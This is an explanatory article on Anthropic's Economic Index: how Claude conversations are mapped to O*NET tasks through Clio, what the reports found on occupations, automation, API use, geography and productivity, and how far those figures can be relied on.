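# Anthropic's Economic Index and the case for AI companies publishing usage data

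## What is the Anthropic Economic Index, and how does it turn conversations into economic data?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people and firms use Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic. The series began in February 2025. For each report, Anthropic's researchers take a large sample of Claude's traffic and have Claude sort it by the kind of work involved and by how the user worked with the model. Later reports also sort it by place. Most of the results are percentages, such as the share of conversations about software or teaching.

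Before 2025, economists had other ways of studying AI at work, but each left something out. Surveys rely on what people say they do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of the Index, cites an August 2024 survey in which 39% of working-age US adults said they had used generative AI. Exposure studies use job descriptions or patents to estimate which tasks AI could do. The best known, by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, predicted that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of 80% of US workers, but it did not establish whether anyone would use them that way. Controlled experiments measure productivity, but in one line of work at a time.

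The companies that run AI models hold the records of how people actually use them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gave four reasons why these companies had published so little of this data: users share sensitive information, reading conversations can distress staff, competitors could learn about a company's customers, and no human team could read enough of the millions of messages sent each day. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* still described such data as "concentrated in a handful of labs".

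The Index measures AI use by task, a unit it takes from labour economics. Since a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, many economists have modelled a job as a bundle of tasks, any of which a person or a machine might do. In this model, a machine can take over debugging without taking over the programmer's whole job. The Index takes its list of tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short task statements, such as modifying existing software to correct errors. Some statements appear under several occupations.

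Anthropic has published six Economic Index reports. *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) followed the founding paper. The third, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, added traffic from the API, which developers and firms use to build Claude into their own software. *Economic primitives*, *Learning curves* and a June report followed in 2026.

| Report | Data period | What it added |
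|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues, February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 for the main results | Matching of chats to work tasks; the split between automation and augmentation |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Automation and augmentation figures for single tasks; 630 categories drawn from the conversations themselves |
| Appel and colleagues, September 2025 | August 2025 | API traffic; countries and US states, with the Anthropic AI Usage Index (a place's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population) |
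| Anthropic, January 2026 | November 2025 | Five "economic primitives": task complexity, skill level, purpose, AI autonomy and task success |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Users' choice of model; differences between new and experienced users |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Spring 2026, including April and May | Continuous sampling; labels for what Claude produces; a survey of users |

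Anthropic had not published a seventh Index report by early December 2026. In mid-November, its dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as the last update. The newest study from the company's economists, *Working with AI* (2026), draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and is not part of the series.

### From a conversation to a task

The founding paper established the basic procedure, though details have changed since February 2025. Handa and colleagues drew one million conversations from the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product for individuals, from 16 to 23 December 2024, and excluded business customers.

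A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each conversation and judged whether it possibly involved an occupational task. The researchers classified 23% of the conversations that passed this screen as non-work, but kept them because most still resembled occupational tasks. Someone planning their own diet, for example, is doing a dietitian's task. The Index therefore counts tasks whether or not the user is at work. In the second report, Anthropic dropped this screen, removed only the conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged, and found similar results.

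Claude then had to match each remaining conversation to an O\*NET task. The full list of tasks was too long for the model to take in at once, so the researchers organised it into a tree. Software converted each task statement into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for statements with similar meanings, and grouped neighbouring statements into batches of about 40. Claude proposed broader headings for each batch, merged duplicates across batches and placed every task under the heading that suited it best. The tree has 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the bottom. The researchers aimed for the same ratio between one level and the next, which would put √(12 × 19,530), or about 484, headings in the middle, close to the actual number.

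For each conversation, Claude picks one of the 12 top headings, then one of the headings beneath it, then one task. A heading has about 40 entries under it on average, so Claude compares roughly 90 descriptions per conversation instead of 19,530. However, if Claude picks the wrong top heading, it can't reach the right task. Claude must also choose a single task even when a conversation covers several. Handa and colleagues tried allowing up to three tasks and saw much the same pattern.

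### From tasks to occupations

The researchers first discard every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 user accounts. This protects users who asked for something unusual and reduces statistical noise. It also removes many tasks, and fewer than a fifth of the O\*NET statements appeared in the results. A missing task may be one that nobody brings to Claude or one that only a few people bring.

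Where several occupations share a task, each receives an equal part of its conversations. Written out, the share of an occupation *o* is

share(*o*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *n*ₜ / *k*ₜ

where the sum runs over the tasks *t* of that occupation, *n*ₜ is the number of conversations that match task *t*, *k*ₜ is the number of occupations that have the task, and *N* is the number of conversations left after the small tasks have gone.

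The following example, with invented labels and numbers, shows the steps. The owner of a bakery asks Claude to tighten a press release about a new shop. The conversation is one of 12,000 in the sample, of which 10,500 pass the screen. Claude classifies it under "communication", then "publicity", then the task "write press releases", which has 600 conversations in total. Three occupations share this task (public relations specialists, fundraisers and event planners), so each is assigned 200 conversations. The bakery owner's conversation therefore counts as a third of a conversation for each occupation, although the owner belongs to none of them. Another 90 conversations match "answer reporters' questions", which only public relations specialists do. A third task of theirs, "organise press conferences", has 40 conversations but is excluded because they came from only 4 accounts. Excluding all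 such tasks removes 500 conversations and leaves 10,000. Public relations specialists end up with 200 + 90 = 290 of these, or 2.9%.

The equal split is a convention that ignores how many people work in each occupation and which one the user is more likely to have. Handa and colleagues tested a separate concern, that programmers who open a new chat for every bug might inflate their own category. Counting accounts instead of conversations hardly changed the distribution across broad occupational categories.

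### Clio and the privacy of users

The classification runs on Clio, a system Anthropic built so that its analysts could study conversations in bulk without reading them. In its general form, Clio works from the bottom up. Claude summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the user's request. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and description. Most analysts see only the groups, but a few authorised staff can open the underlying records.

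Tamkin and colleagues put four barriers between a user and an analyst:

- Claude leaves private details out when it summarises a conversation.
- Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- Claude leaves private details out again when it describes a group.
- A model reads the finished descriptions and removes every group whose description still contains private information.

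"Private" has a broad meaning here. It covers anything that could identify a person, a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

To test the barriers, the researchers had a model grade text from 5,000 conversations at successive stages, on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the first summary. Nearly all the group descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. Because the grader was a version of Claude, the researchers also tested it on 1,237 descriptions, planting invented personal details in about half of them. It judged 98% correctly. This is good evidence that the system catches the kinds of details its designers thought to plant, but weaker evidence about clues that neither the summarising model nor the grading model would recognise as clues.

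Clio also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Methods such as differential privacy put a provable limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, but Tamkin and colleagues found them hard to apply to free-text descriptions and relied on testing instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by researchers outside Anthropic, examines how an attacker might try to extract private information from Clio's summaries.

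The Index's task counts carry less of this risk than Clio's own descriptions do. They use O\*NET tasks in place of Clio's groups, and the wording of those tasks comes from a government database, so nothing a user typed can appear in it. The minimum of 15 conversations and 5 accounts provides most of the protection for these counts. Claude wrote the descriptions of the 630 categories of March 2025 from users' conversations, so all four barriers matter for them.

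To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio recovered the correct topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier than artificial ones. When people compared 100 randomly chosen real conversations with Claude's summaries, they judged 93% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the user's requests when summarizing a long conversation.

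### Automation and augmentation

The task doesn't show how much of the work Claude did, so a separate prompt has Claude label each conversation with one of five patterns, or with none if the pattern is unclear. The Index groups the first two patterns below as automation and the other three as augmentation. The examples come from Handa and colleagues.

- **Directive:** the user hands over a whole task with little further exchange, for example the formatting of a technical document.
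- **Feedback loop:** Claude does the task while the user mainly reports what happened, as when someone pastes in one error message after another from a failing program.
- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude refine something together. The user asks for a marketing strategy, likes the draft and wants concrete metrics added.
- **Learning:** the user wants an explanation, say of how neural networks work.
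- **Validation:** the user has written something, such as a database query, and asks Claude to check it.

Economists usually use "automation" for technology that replaces labour and "augmentation" for technology that makes workers more productive. In the Index, the words describe only the exchange between the user and Claude in the chat. If a user has Claude write a report in one go and then spends hours rewriting it outside the chat, the conversation still counts as automation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than their figure.

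The line between automation and augmentation is also unclear in one case. Under the February 2025 definitions, the feedback in a feedback loop came from the environment, typically as an error message, while a user who asked for changes to a draft was doing task iteration. In June 2026, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop was a user who has an email edited and then asks for it to be more casual. Under the earlier wording, that exchange looks like task iteration, which would make it augmentation instead of automation.

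### Checks by human readers

Handa and colleagues had reviewers check Claude's labels on 150 conversations for the task tree and 150 for the interaction patterns. The reviewers found Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for individual O\*NET tasks. For the interaction patterns, the reviewers used a stricter standard, whether the label was the best of the five, and agreed with Claude in 90.7% of cases.

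These are respectable numbers from a small test. With only 150 examples, the true figure for single tasks could be anywhere from roughly 80% to 91% because of chance alone. The test also used only chats on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets its researchers read those. People who rate an answer may have had an especially good or bad experience, or may use Claude for different work. Handa and colleagues accept that the mix probably differs from ordinary use, but they considered it a better guide than the public collections of chats.

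As a second check, the researchers took about 2.8 million conversations from late November and December 2024, used Clio to group them by topic, and matched whole groups, rather than single conversations, to O\*NET tasks. For broad occupational categories, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. This is partly because O\*NET contains many near-duplicate tasks. For example, one statement about troubleshooting network problems and another about initial debugging describe almost the same activity, so a conversation could be matched to either. The Index's claims about computing occupations as a whole are therefore much more reliable than its claims about a single task within them.

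### From weekly samples to continuous sampling

The method suited chats in which one person wanted one thing, but later reports applied it to other material. The September 2025 API sample consists of a million single prompts with their responses, some of them from the middle of a longer session. The sampled customers account for about half of the API traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. For the geographic figures, Anthropic inferred each user's location from the IP address, as Axios reported in *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). The economic primitives of January 2026 are further questions that Claude answers about each transcript, such as whether it succeeded at the task.

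Long agentic sessions, in which Claude carries out many steps by itself, fit this scheme poorly. They became common with Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products in which the model can work alone for hours. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small API calls. According to Anthropic, each call received its own task label in the March 2026 report, so one job could be recorded as several different tasks. These sessions also contain less user input. In the June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

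Anthropic said it rebuilt the data pipeline in June 2026 because of the growth of these sessions. Claude now also labels what each conversation produced, using more than 30 categories such as documents, explanations and apps, so a long session with one prompt can be classified by its output. Anthropic also added a survey that asks users about their work, and linked about 9,700 users' answers to samples of their sessions. Earlier reports mostly used seven-day samples, with an 11-day sample in March 2025. Anthropic now samples conversations every day and can track use hour by hour.

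Continuous sampling also avoids the risk that a single sampled week is unusual. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, which Anthropic attributed partly to students in some countries being on winter break. In the new daily data, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Two days later, they had fallen steeply.

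## What have the reports found about how Claude is used?

### Tasks and occupations

Programming has been the largest use of Claude since the Index began. In the first report, Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of conversations to computing and mathematical occupations. Arts and media occupations, which include much of the writing and marketing work, came second with 10.3%. The computing share of Claude.ai use peaked at 40% in March 2025, fell to 34% by November and was 35% in February 2026. Very few conversations involve physical work. In the first report, use was highest for occupations in the upper quarter of the wage scale, such as programmers, and low for those at either end, such as waiters and anaesthesiologists.

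Other uses have changed more. Teaching and library tasks, which include help with coursework, rose from 9% of conversations in the first report to 15% in November 2025. Personal conversations rose from 35% of Claude.ai use in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, which Anthropic linked to an influx of more casual users. Over the same three months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, partly because programmers moved to Claude Code, whose traffic the Index counts under the API. The chat figures alone therefore understate how much programming people do with Claude.

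The Index also tracks how many of an occupation's tasks people bring to Claude. In the first report, at least a quarter of tasks appeared in the data for about 36% of occupations, and at least three quarters appeared for only about 4%. About a quarter of physical therapists' tasks appeared, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. In January 2026, Anthropic put the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks in the data at 49%, and it was nearly the same in the February data.

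The 36% came from a single report, while the 49% is cumulative across all of them. Once a task has reached the minimum of 15 conversations and 5 accounts in any report, it stays on the list, even if nobody brings it to Claude again. The cumulative figure therefore can't fall, and it can rise even when use hasn't changed. For example, a task that averages 15 conversations per million would reach the minimum by chance in about half of all million-conversation samples, but would have a more than 90% chance of reaching it at least once in four samples. Some of the 13-point rise probably happened this way. The standstill in February 2026 is easier to interpret, because it means that another million conversations turned up few tasks that earlier reports had missed.

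### Automation and augmentation in chat

Handa and colleagues classified 43% of Claude.ai conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. Anthropic later restated this as 41% and 56%, with the rest in neither group. By August 2025, the share of directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, had grown from 27% to 39%, and automation was more common than augmentation for the first time. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again, and its share had grown slightly further by February 2026.

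| Data, and the Claude model that labelled it | Automation | Augmentation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, as restated in 2026 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025, Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| August 2025, Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | not given | not given |
| November 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

The crossover may depend on a change in the labelling model between reports. In a footnote, Appel and colleagues said they had labelled the August data with the newer Sonnet 4, then again with Sonnet 3.7, the model behind the March 2025 figures. Automation came out at 49% with the newer model and 45% with the older one. They gave no augmentation share for the second run, but about 4% of the August conversations fitted neither group in the first. If that also held for the second, augmentation was at about 51%, six points ahead. For automation to lead with only 45%, more than 10%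 of conversations would have had to fall outside both groups. Automation therefore probably didn't overtake augmentation when the older model did the labelling. Delegation still grew, since Appel and colleagues found directive use rising with either model and across many kinds of occupation.

The return to augmentation in November has the same weakness. Sonnet 4.5 labelled that data, and Anthropic called the effect of such changes modest but gave no figures for a second run. Yet automation fell by 4 points between August and November, the same as the gap between the two models on the August data. The 7-point fall in directive use is harder to explain by labelling alone. Over the whole period, chat has probably stayed close to an even split between automation and augmentation, with somewhat more delegation than at the start.

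Appel and colleagues offered two main explanations for the growth in delegation. If better models caused it, people who do the delegated tasks face a greater risk of displacement. If users had learned to delegate, the workers who adapt best could be in higher demand and earn more. In the March 2026 report, people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated whole tasks less often than newer users and refined their work with Claude more, which is evidence against the second explanation.

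Chat data also leaves out the products built for delegation. In June 2026, Anthropic compared chat and Cowork with Claude Code on "AI autonomy", a rating from 1 to 5 of how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. This differs from automation, since a request to translate a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks, and the rest because they produced different things. The choice of model explains only part of the gap. Claude Code used Opus, a more capable class of model than Sonnet, in 54% of sessions, against 10% in chat and Cowork, but even among sessions that used Sonnet the gap was 0.26 points. People who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate in the first place.

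### How firms use the API

Appel and colleagues' study of API traffic in August 2025 is the most detailed evidence in the Index on how firms use Claude. Computing tasks made up 44% of the traffic and office and administrative tasks about 10%. Automation accounted for 77% of the records and augmentation for 12%. This fits how firms use an API. A company's software sends Claude a document or a customer's question, and the answer goes straight to a customer or into another program.

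Measuring API use one record at a time probably exaggerates the contrast with chat. Each record is a single prompt and response, and Anthropic has no data linking it to earlier exchanges. Task iteration shows up over several turns, so a long collaboration can look like a series of directives if a developer's software sends only the latest request. However, many prompts seem to include some of the earlier exchange. In November 2025, about three quarters of API records counted as automation but only 64% as directive. The other 11% or so must have been feedback loops, which Claude could hardly have recognised without some sign of earlier turns. There is therefore likely a large gap between firms and chat users, but 77% is probably a high estimate.

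Appel and colleagues also asked whether cost determines what firms automate. Anthropic charges API customers by the token, a short piece of text, so tasks with long prompts and answers cost more. In the raw data, Claude was used more for the more expensive kinds of work. Computing tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks and were far more common. But after controlling for occupation type and interaction pattern, the researchers found that Claude was used 0.29% less for tasks that cost 1% more.

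This suggests that firms choose tasks mainly because Claude does them well and they are worth automating, and that cost matters less. But the study compared cheap and expensive tasks at one point in time, with no change in prices, so firms could respond quite differently to a real price cut or a cheaper rival. The researchers set aside the question of rivals and called their analysis preliminary.

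Their third result concerns how much information Claude needs. Across tasks, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so tasks with twice the output have inputs about six times as long. Since customers pay for every token they send, Appel and colleagues assumed that firms send little more than the task requires, and they treated long outputs as a sign of complex work. On this reading, complex tasks need disproportionately more background. A programmer can usually point Claude to a central store of code, but much of the background for a sales strategy is in the heads of the sales staff, and a firm would first have to collect it. Output length is only a rough measure of complexity, though, because a one-word verdict on a long contract may be harder to produce than a long product description. The idea that firms must reorganise before they benefit came up again in November 2026, when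 people at Anthropic's client companies said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They also described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

Anthropic's March report found that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply" by February 2026, while augmentation had risen slightly. If so, much of the share that automation lost must have gone to records classified as neither. A likely cause is the growth of Claude Code, whose many small calls are hard to classify individually. Anthropic also reported that coding was moving from chat into more automated workflows, and automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API traffic since November. It is therefore unlikely that firms were taking work back from Claude.

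### Countries and US states

To compare places of different sizes, Appel and colleagues introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index, or AUI:

AUI = (a place's share of Claude use) ÷ (its share of the working-age population)

An AUI of 1 means that a place's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population. In August 2025, the United States had 21.6% of Claude.ai use and about 6% of the working-age population in the countries compared, so its AUI was about 3.6. India had the second-highest share of use, at 7.2%, but about 27% of the working-age population, so its AUI was 0.27. Because the measure is relative, no country's AUI would change if use doubled everywhere.

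Israel led with an AUI of 7, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.73). Germany, Japan and France were just under 2, while Indonesia (0.36) and Nigeria (0.2) were far lower. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person was associated with about 0.7% more use per person, although Anthropic cautioned in January 2026 that income may only be a proxy for other conditions. In countries with low use, programming made up a larger share of use (over half in India), and people delegated more to Claude even when Appel and colleagues controlled for the mix of tasks.

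Within the United States, the District of Columbia (3.82) and Utah (3.78) were well ahead of California (2.13). Utah's figure may be less reliable because a notable part of its traffic looked like coordinated abuse, although the researchers concluded this didn't drive their results. In November 2025, the share of a state's workers in computing occupations explained nearly two thirds of the differences between states.

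States with low use then began to catch up. Anthropic modelled this with the equation

ln AUI(now) = *β* × ln AUI(three months earlier)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which is zero when the AUI is 1. If *β* is below 1, every state moves towards an AUI of 1, and a smaller *β* means faster movement. Comparing August with November 2025 gave a *β* of about 0.77. At that rate, the gaps shrink by 23% each quarter, and nine tenths of the original gap is gone in a little over two years. For comparison, Anthropic took 0.99 as typical of important technologies in the 20th century, which implies 17 years to close half the gap.

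Random error can produce the same pattern. A state whose August figure was too high by chance will tend to have a lower one in November, and so appear to converge. To reduce this problem, Anthropic used each state's mix of occupations to predict its August AUI, and got a *β* of 0.86 to 0.89, which implies four to five years. Together, the two methods gave a range of 2–5 years. Adding one more quarter of data, from February 2026, roughly doubled the estimate to 5–9 years. These estimates rest on three samples taken over six months.

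Gaps between countries in Claude use per person were stable from August to November 2025, then widened slightly. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

### Success and time saved

With the economic primitives of January 2026, Anthropic tried to measure what people gain from Claude. For a sample of conversations and API records from November 2025, Claude judged whether it had succeeded at the task. It also estimated how long a skilled person would need alone and how long the work took with Claude's help. On these estimates, the average chat task would take 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. The ratio of the two times, which Anthropic calls the speed-up, was about 9 for tasks whose prompts required a high-school education to understand and 12 for those that required a college degree.

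Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chats and 49% of API records. Anthropic suggested that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct. The gap may also have arisen because an API record, which is a single prompt and response, often shows only part of a job. Success fell as tasks got longer. In the API data, the fitted line reached 50% for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In chat, the line fell more slowly, and Anthropic extended it to estimate that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. These figures don't measure how well Claude would do on tasks of those lengths in general, since people choose which tasks to bring and may avoid those they expect Claude to fail.

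Claude supplied both the success ratings and the times. Anthropic's researchers checked the new measures against human judgement on a small set of transcripts and called them "directionally accurate", so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the exact figures.

Anthropic then used the speed-ups to estimate the effect on the US economy. The calculation adds up the time saved on each task, weighted by the task's share of wages, and spreads the gain over ten years. The result was 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth per year. Discounting for failed tasks reduced this to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API. The estimates fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6, when Anthropic also assumed that slow tasks hold up the rest of a job, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but spends as long as before in the classroom.

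The choice of which tasks to count is less visible than either correction but affects the productivity estimate more. Anthropic included only tasks that made up at least 200 of every million conversations, and it chose that cut-off because the result matched an earlier estimate of 1.8 points. Including every task above the privacy minimum would have given about 5 points, so the productivity figure is best treated as an illustration.

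### Do people get better at using Claude?

In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. They might have brought easier work, so Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow tasks, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation, the gap was about 4 points. Anthropic considered this consistent with people learning by practice.

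The gap between longer-term and new users could also appear without anyone learning anything. The data cover only people who still use Claude, and those who got poor results are more likely to have left. For example, if half of all new users have work that suits Claude and succeed 70% of the time, while the other half succeed 60% of the time, new users average 65%. If the second half gives up within six months, the remaining users average 70%, which is 5 points higher although no one has improved. Controlling for the type of task reduces this problem but can't remove it, because two people with the same kind of task may have very different material and standards. Early users may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Following the same people from their first week would be a much better test of whether users learn.

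### What users expect

Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take the Economic Index Survey, which began in April 2026. It linked their answers to as many as 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. Only 12% were women. About 30% worked in computing and 23% in management, compared with 4% and 7% of US workers. The results describe fairly frequent Claude users who chose to answer, and Anthropic says they don't represent the general population.

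More than a third of the respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. One in ten thought it likely that they would lose their own job in that time, while over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work. This held for all six aspects Anthropic asked about, including job security and meaning, and the link was strongest for pay and the ability to find a new job. These users were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much as other users.

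The direction of causation is unclear, because enthusiasts may be more willing to hand work over. Anthropic found that the pattern hardly changed when it controlled for how long people had used Claude.ai, which it treated as a proxy for enthusiasm. This proxy is weak, because someone can sign up early out of curiosity or worry. The answers are also forecasts and self-assessments, and Anthropic notes that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

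## How far can the figures be relied on?

### One company's users

The most serious limit on the Index is its coverage. Every figure describes users of one company's models, who aren't a random sample of AI users. Appel and colleagues gave three reasons why programming is the largest use of Claude: Claude is strong at it, developers take up new tools quickly, and a single developer can usually start without the approvals that medical use would require. Only the first reason is specific to Claude, so programming would probably have a smaller share in data from all AI companies together. The founding paper describes a bias in the other direction. Claude.ai produced only text, so people who need images or video, such as fashion designers, had reason to go elsewhere.

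The Index also misses part of Anthropic's own traffic. Handa and colleagues left out Team and Enterprise accounts, which are the chat plans for businesses. The geographic figures of August 2025 still came only from Free and Pro users. The API sample represents only about half of direct API traffic and leaves out firms that use Claude through another company's service. The country data do not include China, and Appel and colleagues dropped conversations that came through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

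Usage data leaves out people who don't use AI. To cover them, Appel and colleagues used a US Census Bureau survey in which 9.7% of firms reported using AI in August 2025. The share was one in four in the information sector, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. The survey doesn't rely on Claude data, and it supports the Index's finding that use is heaviest in computing work. The low overall rate also means that the API figures described a small minority of American businesses.

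### Comparison with ChatGPT and Copilot

Studies from other AI companies offer a more direct check. OpenAI published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in September 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that looking up information, learning, writing and practical guidance made up a large share of use in that analysis. It doesn't list programming among these uses. Nearly half of all ChatGPT prompts were "asking", more than the share requesting a piece of work. The closest figure for Claude is from June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported that explanations, guidance and similar answers were the main output of about a third of chat and Cowork conversations.

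Some of that gap may come from counting different units. If someone asks ChatGPT three questions and then has it draft a letter, a count of prompts would include three questions and one drafting task. Anthropic would label the whole exchange once, by its main output, which would probably be the letter.

The two companies' results are closer for workplace use. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to employers. The messages date from about six months after each organisation adopted it. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for "technical digital work". Both were among the most common tasks in every major industry group. Engineers and other technical staff made up only about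 11% of weekly users at the average firm, so much of the technical work may come from people in other jobs, although OpenAI lacked job titles for some users.

The companies' figures agree most closely on coding agents. Johnston and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, and found that software work was the most common use among individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Their data also show that Codex's share of usage is much larger when measured by text generated than by number of users. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users opened Codex, yet it produced 16.5% of the text that ChatGPT and Codex generated for individual users. In organisations, 17.3% of users opened it and it produced 63.3% of the text.

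| Data | What the percentages count | Result for technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, August 2025 (Appel and colleagues) | Conversations | 36% match computing tasks |
| Claude API, August 2025 (Appel and colleagues) | Single prompts with their responses | 44% match computing tasks |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, to March 2026 (Chatterji and colleagues) | Users who do a task at least once a week | Nearly half do technical digital work |
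| Codex, June 2026 (Johnston and colleagues) | The average user's mix of requests | Software tasks are the most common |

The categories differ as well. OpenAI's researchers built their own lists of tasks, and "technical digital work" has no equivalent in O\*NET. Microsoft's study of its workplace assistant, 365 Copilot, found that the mix of tasks varied by occupation and industry, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Two companies could therefore report different averages just because they sell to different industries.

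The workplace studies can't be used to check the Index's split between work and personal use, because they cover ChatGPT Enterprise and 365 Copilot, which are sold for work. In the June data, personal use rose from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The Index shows fairly well which office tasks people bring to AI, but it is a poor guide to what the general public does with chatbots.

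### What a matched conversation means

Even for Claude's own users, it is unclear what a match between a conversation and a work task shows. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell discussed this problem in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, a Justified Posteriors podcast episode about the founding paper. In one of the paper's examples, a user's game keeps crashing because the computer has only eight gigabytes of memory. The method matches this conversation to the task of modifying software to improve performance, which belongs to a computing occupation. Benzell objected that the user was obviously someone playing a video game, and suggested removing the word "economic" from the paper's title. Fradkin was more sympathetic, arguing that people who solve a problem themselves instead of paying a professional create value that GDP doesn't count. But he agreed that the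 data needed more context, such as a survey asking users whether they were at work.

Handa and colleagues had conceded much of this, noting for example that instructions for a basic omelette are not a sign of culinary expertise. Anthropic has since added the kind of survey Fradkin wanted and a label for the purpose of each conversation. The label shows that a conversation's purpose is often hard to infer from its task. In June 2026, 42% of conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal, while 82% of those that produced database queries were for work.

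A low share of usage for an occupation's tasks is weak evidence that people in that occupation avoid AI. Managers made up 23% of the survey's respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. This suggests, as Anthropic also says, that managers use Claude mostly for tasks other than management. Fradkin and Benzell had been struck by how little managerial work appeared in the first report, and this explanation is simpler than Benzell's idea that it might point to a skill that AI can't yet supply.

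Benzell also doubted the figures for rare tasks. A task needs only 15 conversations to count as present, yet human reviewers had accepted only 86% of the single-task labels. A rough calculation supports his concern. In a sample of a million conversations, a 14% error rate would put 140,000 under the wrong task, or about seven for each of the 19,530 tasks if the errors were spread evenly. Because real errors cluster on tasks with similar wording, some tasks could reach the minimum of 15 on errors alone. Fradkin suggested testing minimums of 100 or 1,000. This problem affects the count of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks in the data far more than computing's share of conversations.

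O\*NET is an American list applied to users worldwide, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss occupations that matter elsewhere. It is also fixed, so new work that AI creates has no entry and is classified under the nearest existing one. Anthropic's second set of categories, which Claude builds from the conversations, partly makes up for this. In August 2025, around 5% of API traffic fell under one of these categories, developing and evaluating AI systems.

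Anthropic also can't see what happens after a conversation ends. A user may paste Claude's code straight into a product, check it against other sources first, or just take an idea from it. Benzell objected to the terms "automation" and "augmentation" for a different reason. He said that automation has no good definition and should mean a technological change that reduces demand for labour, whereas mechanising a single task can increase that demand. His example was the cotton gin, which mechanised the removal of seeds and made American cotton so competitive that demand for enslaved workers to grow it rose sharply.

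### Shares, volume and value

Most of the Index's figures are shares, and an activity's share can fall while the activity grows. If programming dropped from 40% to 34% of conversations while total conversations tripled, there would be about two and a half times as many programming conversations as before. A reader who saw only the shares might conclude that programmers were losing interest.

OpenAI has published more about growth. Chatterji and colleagues report that the text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among organisations that were already customers at the start. But they don't give absolute totals, and they used only a random sample of customers in their comparison of public companies to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information.

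A task's share of conversations also depends on how often the task comes up. Repairs hardly appear in the first report, but Fradkin pointed out that people might consult an AI every time they repair something and still produce very few such conversations, because they seldom repair anything. Frequency also doesn't measure value. Fradkin said that help interpreting his medical results was probably worth more to him than things he used AI for much more often.

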